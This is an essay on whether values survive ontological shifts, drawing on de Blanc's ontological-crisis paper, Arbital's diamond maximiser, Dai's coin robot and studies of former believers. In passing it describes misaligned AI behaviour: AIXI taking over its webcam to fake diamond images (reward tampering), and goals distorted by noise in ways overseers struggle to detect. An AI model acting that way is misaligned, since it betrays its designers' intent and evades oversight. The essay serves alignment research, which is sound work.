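# Whether keeping one's values through conceptual change is common to learning systems or special to humans

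## The question and the possible answers

Learning can change what kinds of things a person thinks the world contains. A small child comes to treat a ball as still there after it rolls behind the sofa, a student learns that a solid table is mostly empty space, and an adult concludes that nobody has a soul. An agent's *ontology* is the set of things and properties it uses to model the world, and an *ontological shift* is a change in that set. Most people seem to care about much the same things after such a shift as before. The student still loves her brother, even though physics doesn't describe the world in terms of brothers. It is an open question whether any capable learner would keep its values in this way, or whether humans do so because of something peculiar to them. The answer matters to people who build AI systems, because those systems may come to revise their picture of the world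 more often and more deeply than people do.

### A robot that collects spare change

The cryptographer Wei Dai illustrated the difficulty with a household robot designed to find loose change around its owner's house. Its designers give it a world model made up of everyday objects, with school-level physics and crude psychology for the people and pets, and they write its goal as a function over that model. The robot works until a prankster upgrades the world model to modern particle physics. The goal function needs a list of objects with shapes and colours as input, but it now gets particles, so it throws an error and the robot crashes.

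The coins are still behind the cushions, and the robot's new model is more accurate than the old one. But the link between the model and the *value readout* is damaged. The value readout is the part of a system that turns its representation of a situation into a judgement of how good that situation is, and the robot's readout works on only one kind of representation.

Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, used the term *ontological crisis* for what happens when a change in an agent's ontology leaves its goal no longer well defined. A utility function U assigns a number to every state in the old ontology O₀. When the agent adopts a new ontology O₁, U is undefined on the new states, and the agent cannot rank its options until U is translated into O₁. De Blanc proposed an algorithm for this translation in small models and ended by urging researchers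 to find out "what cognitive algorithms humans use" to do the same.

Unlike the robot, a person who takes a course in particle physics can come home, find a coin under the cushion and pocket it without anyone translating anything for her. The comparison is a little unfair, because the prankster took away the robot's old model, while the physics course left hers in place. (Dai himself suspects that people mostly keep their everyday model and add the physics alongside it.) Still, the difference needs explaining. Something in a person either protects the old concepts or carries what she cares about over to the new ones, and the robot has nothing that does either.

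A *value* here means a lasting tendency to choose for the sake of something the agent represents, such as a friend's welfare. A value is *ontology-robust* if it still guides choice towards what it was about after an ontological shift. A change in behaviour does not by itself show that a value was lost, because the agent may only have changed its beliefs about means. For example, a mother who used to pray over her sick child will behave quite differently once she stops believing that prayer heals, but she is just as concerned for the child.

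An agent's survival is also easy to confuse with the survival of its values. The anarchist writer William Gillis (2016), in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*, says that humans "weather ontological crises amazingly well", and people often make similar claims. But Gillis is impressed that people keep functioning, and on his account they do so by letting their values drift. Someone who loses one set of purposes and finds another has weathered the crisis, but their old values were not ontology-robust.

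Some conceptual shifts leave it unclear what robustness would mean. Someone who learns that a coin is made of particles can still want the coin. But if souls do not exist, a wish to save them has no object. It is then debatable whether a new concern for people's happiness is the old value in a better form or a replacement for it.

### How a value can fail to come through

An agent can lose the concept its goal depends on. This happens to the coin robot, and it could happen to de Blanc's own example, an agent whose task is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its designers define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a model based on quantum physics, in which atoms are not basic and may not appear at all, the definition may no longer refer to anything in the model.

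An agent can also keep the concept and stop caring about anything in its actual surroundings. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend), describes an imaginary agent that wants as much diamond as possible. The agent can only consider universes built from indivisible atoms, and it scores each one by counting carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. It then sees experimental evidence for nuclear and quantum physics. An engineer would like it to conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons and some electrons, and to carry on. But it has no such hypothesis, so it settles on the simplest one available, that a gigantic computer made of indivisible atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding it the results. It then tries to increase the amount of diamond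 in the universe outside that computer. The article points out that an agent would behave the same way if it gave every universe made of quarks the same score, however many diamonds there were in it.

Some people feel that love or happiness no longer matters when they hear that humans are "mere" collections of atoms. Arbital interprets this in the same way, suggesting that they cannot find the things they value in the new description.

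Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* describes an invented species that values warmth for its own sake and then learns that heat is the disordered motion of particles. A member of the species could decide that nothing is really warm and give up the value, or she could go on prizing warm summers, now knowing what warmth is made of. Both outcomes are stable, because an agent who has erased all feeling about warmth does not want the feeling back. A confused agent therefore can't choose between them just by trying to be consistent. This removes the easiest argument that intelligence alone makes values robust, which is that a clever enough agent would see that dropping the value was an error. If capable learners do generally keep their values, it has to be because of how they learn.

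Finally, a value can have several translations, and the agent can pick one that its designers would reject. Suppose engineers repair the coin robot by redefining a coin as a copper-nickel disc of a certain width. Every coin it has ever picked up fits this definition, but so do many arcade tokens. Defining a coin as a disc that a government mint issued fits all the old coins equally well and excludes the tokens. This is *underdetermination*, where several translations of a value fit all the old cases but give different results in new ones. Arbital's example is carbon-14, which bonds just as ordinary carbon does but has two extra neutrons. Nothing in the agent's history settles whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts. The article draws a parallel with redefining "person" in terms of brain regions and mental abilities. Anyone who does this also decides how much chimpanzees matter, perhaps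 without noticing.

A crash is hard to miss, but a bad translation can look like success for years if nobody brings the robot a token. The coin robot's designers can at least object when it gets a case wrong. A person can only check her judgment against what she valued earlier, and she may never have had a view about the new case.

### Four answers

The *general convergence* answer is that ontology-robustness is a *convergent property*, one that many different learning systems acquire without anyone building it in. On this view, a learner capable enough to revise its ontology will ordinarily be capable enough to keep its values when it does. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, defends a version of this answer by arguing that a learner never has a single ontology to lose.

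*Conditional convergence* is the view that robustness arises without special design, but only given the right architecture or training data. Gillis comes close to this view. He thinks people cope because a human mind is a loose collection of partial selves, each of which works through the conceptual change separately before the results merge. He also credits life among other people, which he thinks has made human brains good at merging points of view. He adds that people with a sharper sense of self or less empathy tend to be more brittle, but offers no data for this.

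The *special adaptation* answer is that humans have inherited machinery, shaped by selection, without which they would not keep their values through conceptual change. The obvious candidate is *innate reward circuitry*, the inherited brain systems that produce reward from fairly simple signals before a child has learned any concepts. Arbital suggests a related candidate, that humans evolved standard ways of representing colours and other people, together with desires that bind to those representations. Learning physics does not remove these representations or desires. Gillis's view partly fits this answer, since he calls the human ability to hold many perspectives innate.

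*Apparent robustness.* Humans are much less robust than they look. They seem steady because they seldom let a new ontology affect their everyday decisions, and because those who break down are few or keep quiet. Even Gillis, who is impressed by human resilience, accepts that after very large changes of worldview a few people kill themselves or join a cult.

The four answers imply different things about other learners:

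| Answer | Animals | Children | AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| General convergence | Any animal that learns a rich model of its world keeps its attachments when the model changes, whether it is an ape, a crow or an octopus | Robustness grows with general learning, even in children whose reward systems are unusual | Capable systems keep their goals under most architectures and training methods |
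| Conditional convergence | Some species do much better than others of equal intelligence, perhaps the social ones | Experience matters, for instance practice in taking other people's points of view | Equally capable systems differ, depending on how and on what their developers trained them |
| Special adaptation | Robustness follows shared inherited machinery, so apes resemble humans more than octopuses do | It depends on that machinery, and an injury or inherited difference could remove it while leaving learning intact | Systems without an engineered equivalent fail, however capable they are |
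| Apparent robustness | Animals look steady because they rarely replace a concept they act on | Values hold until a new ontology enters daily decisions, and then they move | Systems that really act on a new ontology lose or bend their values, and the human record offers no reassurance |

Some of these predictions are much easier to test than others. It is hard to tell when an octopus has changed its ontology, and harder to tell what it valued beforehand. AI systems allow cleaner comparisons, because developers can train two systems differently and give both the same new facts. But many current systems learn from enormous amounts of human writing, in which people describe the world in terms of physics and still love their families. If such a system keeps its values, that might be because learners in general do, or because it learned to do so from the text. A system that kept its goals without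 ever having seen human writing would be much better evidence for general convergence.

### Why "learned" and "evolved" can both be true

The dispute is about more than whether humans learn robustness or are born with it, as work by the alignment researcher Alex Turner helps to show. He argues in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that genes cannot wire up a circuit that fires whenever a person thinks about death. The concept of death forms during life, at no predictable place in the brain, so the genome cannot specify where to connect the circuit. The same goes for ontological shifts. When a child learns that animals consist of cells, no inherited circuit can detect this and start a repair routine.

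If Turner is right, this rules out only one crude form of special adaptation. On his account, the genome still specifies the learning architecture, the reward system and the settings under which different brain regions learn. He compares this to how AI developers choose a training algorithm and a dataset, which indirectly shape everything the network comes to represent, though the developers can't say in advance where it will store the concept of a tree. A critic replied beneath the essay that a good deal of control circuitry evolved before the cortex existed, and that new concepts get tied to this older circuitry through bodily signals such as fear. Turner responded by asking for the evidence.

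Turner also cites an old dispute over why chicks peck. Konrad Lorenz, one of the founders of the study of animal behaviour, held that they peck by instinct. Daniel Lehrman objected that research by Kuo had traced the pecking back to movements the embryo makes inside the egg. So pecking has a developmental history, and calling it innate doesn't explain how it comes about. But Lorenz's description is also correct, because chick after chick goes through that same history, in an egg and a body that evolution shaped.

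General convergence and special adaptation predict different outcomes for a learner with as much capacity and experience as a human but a different reward system and architecture. If its values would survive conceptual change, evolution gave humans nothing for this purpose that a working learner would lack. If they wouldn't, human values survive because of some inherited part of the human learning process, even though each person acquires each value by learning. In intermediate cases, selection might have produced a setting that one in three workable designs would share, or one in a million. Somewhere in that range, "special adaptation" becomes a more natural description than "conditional convergence".

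### Keeping a value and having a good one

An ontology-robust value can be terrible. A torturer who learns from neuroscience that pain is activity in nerve cells, and still wants to cause it, has kept his value through the conceptual change. Losing a value can also be an improvement, as when someone who despised a lower caste as spiritually unclean stops believing in spiritual uncleanness and loses the contempt too. Arbital explicitly presents rescuing the utility function as a normative principle, which holds that discoveries about what things are made of should by default leave people's values unchanged. Whether people or machines actually behave that way is a separate, factual question.

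For AI, general convergence is therefore good news only if the system's values were good to begin with, because a system that came out of training with a subtly wrong goal would hold on to it just as firmly. Gillis finds some comfort in the opposite view. He argues that an AI capable of pioneering science would have to be open to value drift, so a paperclip maximiser (the stock example of a powerful AI with a worthless goal) would drift to some other goal before it became dangerous. He admits that the new goal might be "weirdly alien", which makes this less reassuring. His argument also depends on the claim, which he states but does not establish, that only a loose, drifting mind like the human one can get through an ontological crisis. An agent that could deliberately translate its goal from the old ontology to the new could do pioneering science and still pursue paperclips.

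## Translating a goal explicitly from one ontology to another

The coin robot crashed because it had no way to get from particles back to coins. In a 2011 paper, de Blanc tries to provide one for very simple agents. His method gives a sensible answer on the example he chose, but a small change to that example produces a case the method doesn't settle.

### Finding old states for new ones

De Blanc works with *finite state models*, which have a fixed number of hidden states that the agent never observes directly. At each time step, the agent acts, the model moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the action and the previous state, and the new state produces an observation. For each action x, a transition matrix Tˣ lists the probability of each next state given each current state. An output matrix A lists the probability of each observation in each state. An agent with four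 states, two actions and three possible observations needs two 4×4 transition matrices and one 3×4 output matrix.

U is again the agent's utility function on its old ontology O₀, and O₁ is the new ontology. De Blanc proposes giving each new state the utility of the old state it corresponds to. The correspondence is a function φ from O₁ to O₀, and the translated utility function is U∘φ, which means "apply φ, then U". φ goes from new states to old ones because the agent now thinks in new states but has utilities only for old ones.

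φ is also stochastic. For a single new state it can return a probability distribution over several old states, and the new state's utility is then the weighted average of theirs.

The hard part is finding φ. De Blanc wants it to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are named. If the models are identical apart from these names, φ should match their states one to one, and if they are nearly identical, the match should be nearly one to one. He expects the models to be fairly similar because both describe the same world.

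He therefore looks for φ and a map in the other direction that let each model stand in for the other. He writes the second map as φ⁻¹, although it may not be a true inverse. To predict what happens if it moves left, the agent could use the new model directly, or it could translate its situation into the old ontology, make the prediction there, and translate the result back. With a good pair of maps the two predictions nearly agree, so φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ is close to T₁ˣ for every action x. The same should hold when the new model stands in for the old one. Corresponding states should also produce the same observations, so A₀φ should be close to A₁ and A₁φ⁻¹ close to A₀.

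To measure closeness de Blanc uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. For a true distribution p and an approximation q it is D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), which is zero when the two are the same and grows when q gives a low probability to things that p makes likely. For matrices he adds up the divergences of the columns. The best φ and φ⁻¹ are the pair that minimises

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

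(The formula in the paper has an extra factor in the second and fourth terms, which makes the matrices impossible to multiply. The terms above follow de Blanc's description in words.)

In an online discussion of Peter de Blanc's paper *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, one reader asked why he had chosen this measure, given that D(p‖q) and D(q‖p) generally differ. The sum is still symmetric between the two ontologies, since each serves once as the true model. But de Blanc doesn't argue for this measure over the alternatives, and a different one might produce a different φ in close cases.

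### A corridor with one square too many

De Blanc tests the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and if it tries to move past an end, it stays where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

Most people would say that the agent should still go to the right end. De Blanc allows that someone might, at a stretch, prefer the square just before it, since the corridor is longer than the agent thought. He ran a hill-climbing program, which starts with random maps and keeps making small improvements until none helps. It got stuck at several different local optima. The best of ten runs produced this φ:

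| | New square 1 | New square 2 | New square 3 | New square 4 | New square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old square 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old square 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old square 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old square 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two new squares at each end match the two old squares at that end, and the new middle square is about half old square 2 and half old square 3. The old goal gave the four squares the utilities (0, 0, 0, 1). Multiplying these by φ gives (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) for the five new squares, so the agent still goes to the right end.

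The two models can't reproduce each other's predictions exactly. If the agent moves left from the right end of the real corridor, it reaches new square 4. To predict this move through the old ontology, it starts in old square 4, moves to old square 3 and translates back. The published φ⁻¹ then gives new square 4 a probability of 0.715 and the middle square 0.283.

De Blanc remarks that translating from one ontology to the other and back nearly recovers the original information. That is fair for the old squares, each of which returns to itself with a probability of at least 0.85. But the new middle square returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276, which is lower than its probability of returning as either neighbour. Some information had to be lost because four states can't distinguish five, and the loss falls on the square that the old ontology left out.

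This loss doesn't matter to an agent that wants to be at the right end. But suppose its goal had been to stand in the third square. De Blanc doesn't try this case, but we can calculate the result from his published matrix. The old utilities (0, 0, 1, 0) become (0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0), so new square 4 gets full utility and the middle square gets about half.

In the old corridor, the third square from the left was also the second from the right. In the new one these are different squares, and the translation favours the second from the right, square 4. That square behaves more like old square 3, since one step to the right brings the end of the corridor into view. The third from the left is now the middle square, two steps from either end, so it resembles old squares 2 and 3 equally. Nothing in the agent's goal supports favouring square 4. Its programmer may have wanted it in the third square from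 the left because there was a door there, but the old model had no doors.

This happens to do no harm to De Blanc's agent, which must move at every step unless it is at one of the ends. Its best policy is therefore to shuttle between the middle square and new square 4. This averages 0.748 per step on the translated scores and puts the agent in the right square half the time on either reading of the goal, which is the most it can achieve. If the agent could stand still anywhere and φ stayed the same, it would go to new square 4 and remain there, giving itself a perfect score while never again visiting the third square from the left.

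A goal with degrees translates better. If the agent prefers to be further right, with old utilities (0, 1, 2, 3), the same matrix gives (0, 1, 1.495, 2, 3), which preserves the order and places the new square between its neighbours. So whether a translation works depends on the goal as well as on the two ontologies. *Ontological Crises* (2018), a post on the Bayesian Investor blog, criticises writers on this subject for usually picking examples where it is fairly obvious how people would want to resolve the crisis. Reaching the right end of a corridor is one of these examples, and the agent can even see when it has arrived.

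### What the method takes for granted

De Blanc acknowledges most of the method's limits. He says it is ad hoc, works only for a certain class of ontologies, and would take too much computation for large ones. Local optima would also be a worse problem with large ontologies. In the corridor example, a person can look at the matrix and see whether it makes sense, but nobody could do that for two models with a million states each. One reader in the online discussion thought looking for specific algorithms was "doomed or at least highly premature", because choosing and upgrading an ontology raises so many hard philosophical problems.

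The method also assumes that the agent's actions and possible observations stay the same. The translation depends heavily on this assumption, because it relates the two models through what they share, such as the meanings of "move left" and "I see the right end." De Blanc leaves it to others to work out what to do when someone replaces the agent's sensors or motors, or when the new model uses time steps of a different length.

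The procedure minimises mismatch, so it will also produce a best match when every match is bad. If the old ontology contained souls and the new one doesn't, the procedure will still assign each new state to whichever old states it resembles most, and the agent will keep pursuing a goal that may no longer make sense. A large remaining mismatch could serve as a warning, though de Blanc doesn't propose this.

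Sometimes science supplies a much better translation than a search could. Pärnpuu (2016), in the philosophy thesis *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, borrows the idea of a *bridge law* from philosophers of science such as Ernest Nagel and Jerry Fodor. A bridge law connects a term in one theory with a term in another, as the molecular theory of heat connects temperature with the motion of molecules. An agent that has learned such a law can restate its goal directly. Pärnpuu contrasts these cases with ones where the same higher-level thing can have several physical bases. Pain in a human and pain in a chimpanzee may involve different physical states, so no single translation of "pain" into physics will work for both. He advises researchers to start with the easy cases, and leaves open whether these might eventually lead to a general solution.

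De Blanc hoped that programmers could do all the translating before switching the agent on. They would write down a family of possible ontologies and define utilities on one of them, and the method would define utilities on the others. But this only helps if the family includes the ontology that the agent eventually adopts. Pärnpuu points out that an agent might learn of structure that its developers know nothing about and so can't list beforehand.

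### Goals about the agent's own inputs

The problem disappears if the goal refers only to what the agent perceives. A camera that sends the agent strings of bits will keep doing so even if the agent changes its mind about what the world contains.

Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI has unlimited computing power and considers every program that might be turning its actions into its observations and rewards. It gives more weight to programs that predicted the past correctly, then chooses the action with the highest expected reward over some period. It can completely replace its best theory of the world and will still act to get a high number in its reward channel.

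De Blanc rejects this solution because it gives the agent the wrong goal. People who build an agent want it to change something in the world, and the reward is only a stand-in for that change. A capable agent may find it easier to manipulate the reward signal than to make the change. Arbital gives the example of an AIXI that wants to see pictures of diamonds. It could build a device that takes over its webcam and shows it those pictures, even if no diamonds exist. AIXI's goal is stable, but it is not ontology-robust in any useful sense, because it was only ever about its inputs.

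De Blanc says that humans and other animals rely partly on this kind of reinforcement learning, "but not entirely so". Sugar tastes sweet whatever theory of sugar a person holds, so someone who learns some chemistry will probably go on liking cake. Concern for a friend's welfare is harder to explain this way, since most people would not accept a convincing illusion of a happy friend in place of the real thing.

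It is also hard to add a goal about the outside world to AIXI afterwards. Its hypotheses can be any programs, and a programmer can interpret only their outputs, which are predictions about the webcam. One of these programs may contain a detailed model of every atom, but nobody knows in what format. Arbital describes an extreme possibility, in which a program predicts the webcam by simulating a universe, finding an intelligent civilisation in it and giving that civilisation a reason to make the predictions. A formula for "amount of diamond" would then have to locate the concept of diamond in the minds of simulated aliens.

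### The diamond maximiser

The complexity of human values may not be the only reason it is hard to give a machine a goal. In *Diamond maximizer*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) proposed a test case without that complexity, which is to describe a program that would create as much diamond as physically possible, given enormous computing power. As in Arbital's example, he measures diamond by counting carbon atoms bonded to four others, but he defines a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons. The agent's utility is the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded in this way over the whole history of the universe.

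Because the definition allows "any number of neutrons", a diamond made of carbon-14 counts. Yudkowsky could specify this because he knows about neutrons, but a programmer in 1900 could not have, since an author can only resolve ambiguities they are able to recognize.

In a simplified version, the agent runs on a computer separate from the world it models, and it faces no other agents like itself. Yudkowsky thinks the main remaining difficulty is *ontology identification*, picking out diamond in the agent's world model whatever form that model takes. Arbital divides this into two parts. The programmers may not know what diamonds ultimately consist of, since there could be undiscovered physics below the level of quarks. Even if they did know, they might not be able to find the diamonds in the agent's model.

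Arbital describes several approaches. The programmers could restrict the agent to hypotheses in a language that people can read, built from objects, causes and categories, and hope that the best hypothesis has "diamond" as one of its categories. That depends on how far different learners arrive at the same concepts. They could also write a program that searches the agent's model for the structure of diamond, such as things that bond to four others of the same kind, and run it again whenever the model changes. Or they could show the agent labelled pictures and make its goal refer to whatever caused them. If several things in the model fit, the agent could ask its programmers which one they meant, but then it would also need a way to find its programmers in the new model.

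None of these is a finished method. Arbital adds that a realistic agent would need a map with several levels, so that it could think about wings when designing an aeroplane and about atoms when doing chemistry, and that nobody has worked out how to do probability theory on such a map. Long before an agent discovers anything below quarks, it will probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds, and that change will cause problems for a goal that depends on the old representation.

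People disagree about how much can be learned from the test case. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, commented beneath Yudkowsky's article that he doubted the test case was much easier than the real problem. An unnamed commenter on Arbital's article called the difficulty an artefact of the example. The commenter argued that diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition straight into a model of the world, an approach the commenter thought was a dead end in any case. On this view, an agent that had learned what a programmer is could repeat the same learning process under a new physical theory, but more likely its idea of a programmer would adjust along with its other beliefs.

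### An agent that never changes its ontology

In 2011 Stuart Armstrong, who also works on AI alignment, drew up an informal typology of what might happen when translation fails, which Pärnpuu reproduces. If the world becomes incomprehensible to the AI, which Armstrong thinks very unlikely, there is no danger. If its utility function is so scrambled that its actions can't affect its score, the danger is low. If the function is scrambled but the AI can still affect its score, he rates the situation as very dangerous, though people may be able to detect the change. The worst case is a utility function that resembles the old one with a lot of noise added, because the change is difficult to detect. A little noise is somewhat less bad, since some safety precautions might still work.

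These ratings are Armstrong's judgements and aren't based on experiments. But they fit the examples so far, since the coin robot's crash was harmless and an agent one step from the right square of a corridor is easy to overlook.

A commenter on the typology questioned whether such an agent would have a crisis at all. If designers write both the agent's *prior* (the probabilities it initially assigns to ways the world might be) and its utility function in terms of the same ontology, the agent can never abandon that ontology, because it has no hypotheses outside it. Strange evidence will either confuse it more and more or, if the prior is rich enough, lead it to explain the evidence in terms of the old ontology. In both cases the utility function remains defined for every hypothesis the agent considers. Arbital's atomic agent did the latter when it explained quantum physics by supposing that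 a giant computer made of atoms was simulating it. Its goal stayed the same but no longer corresponded to the diamonds its designers cared about.

The reply is correct about agents of this design. It also shows that in de Blanc's version of the problem, the goal becomes undefined only if somebody writes it by hand in terms of one model and something other than the agent's ordinary updating then replaces that model, as the prankster did to the coin robot.

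Pärnpuu reads the problem more broadly. He argues that it mostly doesn't depend on a system's architecture, because it comes from wanting the system to keep doing the same job while its picture of the world changes. He considers the objection that some systems have no fixed goals to preserve, and answers that even these must connect what they currently want with what they currently believe. That seems right, but the connection needn't be a formula that breaks when the system's picture of the world changes. The system could instead learn the connection and keep adjusting it.

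The same commenter on Armstrong's typology thought it unlikely that anyone would build an advanced AI by writing its prior and utility function in one ontology. The commenter argued that in more realistic designs, what matters is whether values generalise well to new situations of any kind, and that values which do so before an ontological crisis are overwhelmingly likely to keep doing so through it. This prediction would support the general convergence answer, but it has no evidence behind it. Learning also doesn't remove the ambiguity in the corridor. An agent that had learned from experience to value the third of four squares would have no more reason than de Blanc's agent to prefer either of the two candidate squares in a five-square model.

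De Blanc comes close to this view at the end of his paper, where he suggests giving an agent a single model with utilities for only some of its states and letting it generalise to the others. Translation between ontologies would then be a special case of extending a value from familiar situations to unfamiliar ones. People and trained AI systems have to do this all the time, and nobody writes down their values as functions over a list of states. They face a problem like the coin robot's, since a value readout trained on one set of representations may fail when further learning changes them. But the same learning can also change the readout, which the robot had no way to do.

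## How well human values survive conceptual change

Three of the four answers assume that humans keep their values when their picture of the world changes. If they don't, there is nothing for learning or evolution to explain. Wei Dai gave a reason to doubt the assumption in the 2012 essay that introduced the coin robot. He argued that people have never translated their values into the ontology of physics, because they have never given up the everyday ontology those values belong to.

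### Keeping the everyday world

According to Dai, the basic kinds of thing in people's everyday model of the world are oneself, other people and "dumb matter", and people's values depend on this division. They represent someone's pain almost as a label attached to that person. They can be selfish simply by treating the object labelled "self" differently from the rest. Physics has no such labels, so an agent that modelled the world only as particles would need a detailed description of itself before it could be selfish.

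Dai says that a person who learns physics keeps the everyday model and adds some rules for using physics formulas in special cases. An engineer can calculate the load on a bridge and later comfort a friend without asking which movements of particles make up the friend's distress. Dai calls this arrangement "rather clever" because it lets people use the new knowledge without having to answer that question. But it also means that if a student still loves her brother after learning physics, this is weak evidence that her values are robust to conceptual change, because she never had to work out what her brother is in terms of particles.

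The Bayesian Investor post *Ontological Crises* gives a similar example involving time. On one moral view, only people who exist now matter. But according to relativity, observers moving at different speeds disagree about what is happening "now" in a distant galaxy, and the blogger finds it mind-boggling to sort people there into real and unreal by date. The sorting seems reasonable again when the blogger switches back to a Newtonian model, which has one clock for the whole universe.

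One reader of Dai's essay thought people's values already apply to a world of particles. The physical world produces a person's everyday model of the world, and that model produces her value judgments. Together these steps lead from the physical world to a judgment, even though she couldn't write the process down. This seems right wherever the everyday model works, but the combined process gives no clear answer where the model gives none.

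Dai doubts that the arrangement can last because he expects such cases to become common. He imagines people with vast numbers of copies of themselves running on strange hardware, and group minds with no clear boundaries between their members. Derek Parfit's thought experiments about personal identity raise the same difficulty. Someone who wants everyone's views to count equally would have to decide how many votes a person with a thousand copies gets. Milder cases already exist, such as disagreements about when a fetus begins to feel pain and which animals feel it, and the everyday model settles neither question.

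Dai also takes seriously the possibility that no good translation exists. Evolution put the everyday model together piecemeal, so there may be no principled way to translate values from it into physics. In that case, people who fall into nihilism when they think this through might not be making a mistake.

### Physics students and the role of intelligence

The question came up again in 2026, in the discussion of the essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*. The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent of any level of intelligence can have almost any goal. According to the essay, such agents are possible, but real ones would probably not keep a goal like making paperclips as they became more intelligent. The essay argues that an agent expresses its goal in terms of its ontology, which changes as the agent becomes more intelligent, so the goal is likely to change too. "Paperclip"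 is a rough, human-scale concept, and an agent that thought in terms of more basic physics would have to keep translating it, which would take extra effort.

The author offers human history as weak evidence that values survive conceptual change. Old urges to explore and to gain status have led to rockets and abstract mathematics as people applied them to a wider world. But this happened over many generations, so we can learn little from it about what happens to one person's values when she changes her mind.

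A commenter replied that humans keep their goals with hardly any trouble when their ontology changes. Physics undergraduates don't usually change their taste in art or stop having sex after an introductory course in quantum mechanics. Another reader answered that this depends on the change, because gaining or losing belief in an all-powerful, good creator can alter people's goals a great deal. This reader also expected new ideas about what a person is to have more effect than learning that solid objects are really interacting forces.

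Quantum mechanics is a far bigger shift than learning about solid objects. On the many-worlds interpretation, the universe doesn't have a single history. But a student can pass an exam on quantum mechanics and never use it when she chooses a painting or a partner. As we would expect from Dai's account, how much a theory changes physics is a poor guide to how much it will disturb anyone's values.

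The essay's author objected that a college course doesn't make anyone vastly more intelligent. The commenter thought this changed the subject. The author had argued that greater intelligence changes an agent's ontology and that the new ontology then changes its goals. If the second step is correct, learning quantum mechanics should have changed the students' goals, whatever led them to study it. If goals change only when intelligence rises enormously, intelligence may change them directly, with the new ontology as a side effect. The author replied that intelligence had been part of the argument all along, then ended the discussion.

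The students show that not every ontological shift changes an agent's goals, but they don't refute the reader who brought up religion, who claimed only that some shifts do. Intelligence and ontology may also matter in combination. A much more intelligent student might work out what quantum mechanics implies about personal identity and be unable to ignore it outside the lecture hall. The new ontology would then change her values, but only because she was able to apply it.

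Studies of people can help with part of this dispute, because people sometimes give up a major belief without becoming any more intelligent. The essay accepts human evidence as a test. It says that strong evidence against its thesis would be a finding that reflection doesn't tend to unsettle narrow goals in humans or AI systems.

### Losing God

Ontological shifts affect old concepts in different ways. In a *reduction*, a person keeps the concept and learns what the thing consists of, as with solid tables. In a *removal*, she concludes that the thing doesn't exist, as with souls. In a *replacement*, she adopts a new concept that serves most of the same purposes as the old one but categorizes things differently. The physics students' concepts of friends and paintings went through a reduction, and their feelings about them apparently stayed the same, although nobody in the discussion offered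 data. One reader of Dai's essay thought removals must be much harder to handle. A person can restate a value in terms of what its object consists of only if the object exists.

Losing faith removes gods from a person's picture of the world, a change psychologists have studied at some length. Dai considers it mild, because a world of gods, oneself, other people and matter isn't very different from the same world with the number of gods set to zero. A reader disagreed, imagining a believer who derives every duty from the rule that people ought to do what God wants. Without God, she would have no duties left. Dai doubted that anyone is like this, since religious people often do things they believe God forbids. He thinks God's approval is one consideration among many, and that people who lose their faith fall back on the others.

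If Dai is right, former believers should keep most of their ordinary values. *Religious residue* (Van Tongeren et al., 2021) compared religious, formerly religious and never-religious people. Its first study had 3,071 participants from the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong, of whom about 21 percent were formerly religious. *People who have lost their religion show “residues” of religious past* (Young, 2020) reports that religious participants rated themselves as the most helpful and were the keenest for everyone in a group to do well, followed by former believers and then the never-religious.

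The second study, with 1,626 people, also measured behaviour. Participants could donate part of their payment to Save the Children, and former believers gave less than current believers but more than people who had never believed. Participants could also offer 5 to 15 minutes for an extra survey, and among those who agreed, current believers offered more time than either other group. Young points out that everyone had first answered questions about their religious identity, which may have prompted current and former believers to be generous. Van Tongeren thinks this is unlikely because the participants answered so many different questions.

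It is hard to tell from this pattern whether anyone's values changed. Leaving religion may have made some people less generous, or the people who left may always have been less generous than those who stayed. The third study comes closer to an answer because it used survey data from 31,604 New Zealand voters, collected between 2009 and 2017. In any given year, a participant was much more likely to leave religion and still volunteer than to leave religion and stop. Young notes that many non-religious people volunteer too, so volunteering may matter to people for reasons unconnected with religion. This counts against the idea of a specifically religious residue, but it makes little difference to whether the values are robust, since these people went on helping others either way.

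Other studies have looked at values more directly:

- In *Religious Identity and Morality*, researchers found the same descending order for the five "moral foundations" that psychologists commonly measure (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity). They found it first among 312 people and then among 957.
- For *The values of religious nones, dones, and sacralized Americans* (2021), researchers put the same questions to a group of adolescents over 10 to 11 years, until they were in their mid-to-late twenties. As the researchers explain in ChurchLeaders' *Done With Religion?*, those who had left religion cared less about security, conformity and tradition than those who had stayed, but more than those who had never been religious. On benevolence, the difference between leavers and the never-religious was not statistically significant.

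Even a study that found no religious residue could fit Dai's view. If people who never believed care about cooperation as much as believers do, religion probably isn't why believers care, so losing it wouldn't make them care less.

Participants who became religious during the ten-year study valued security even more than those who had been religious throughout. In the University of Nebraska–Lincoln article *‘Residue effect’*, one of the researchers said the study couldn't show whether they came to value security through their new religion or joined because they already valued it. The same uncertainty applies to people who leave religion.

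Even preferences that seem to depend on religion can linger after people leave it. In *No Longer Religious, but Still Spending Money Religiously*, DeWall and Van Tongeren ran three studies with 2,214 people in total. The results supported their prediction that former believers would still like religious products more than people who had never believed. The preference may persist out of habit, or some of these people may still believe. The researchers sorted participants by whether they identified as religious, and a woman can stop calling herself a Catholic without changing her mind about God, in which case her values have not had to survive a conceptual change.

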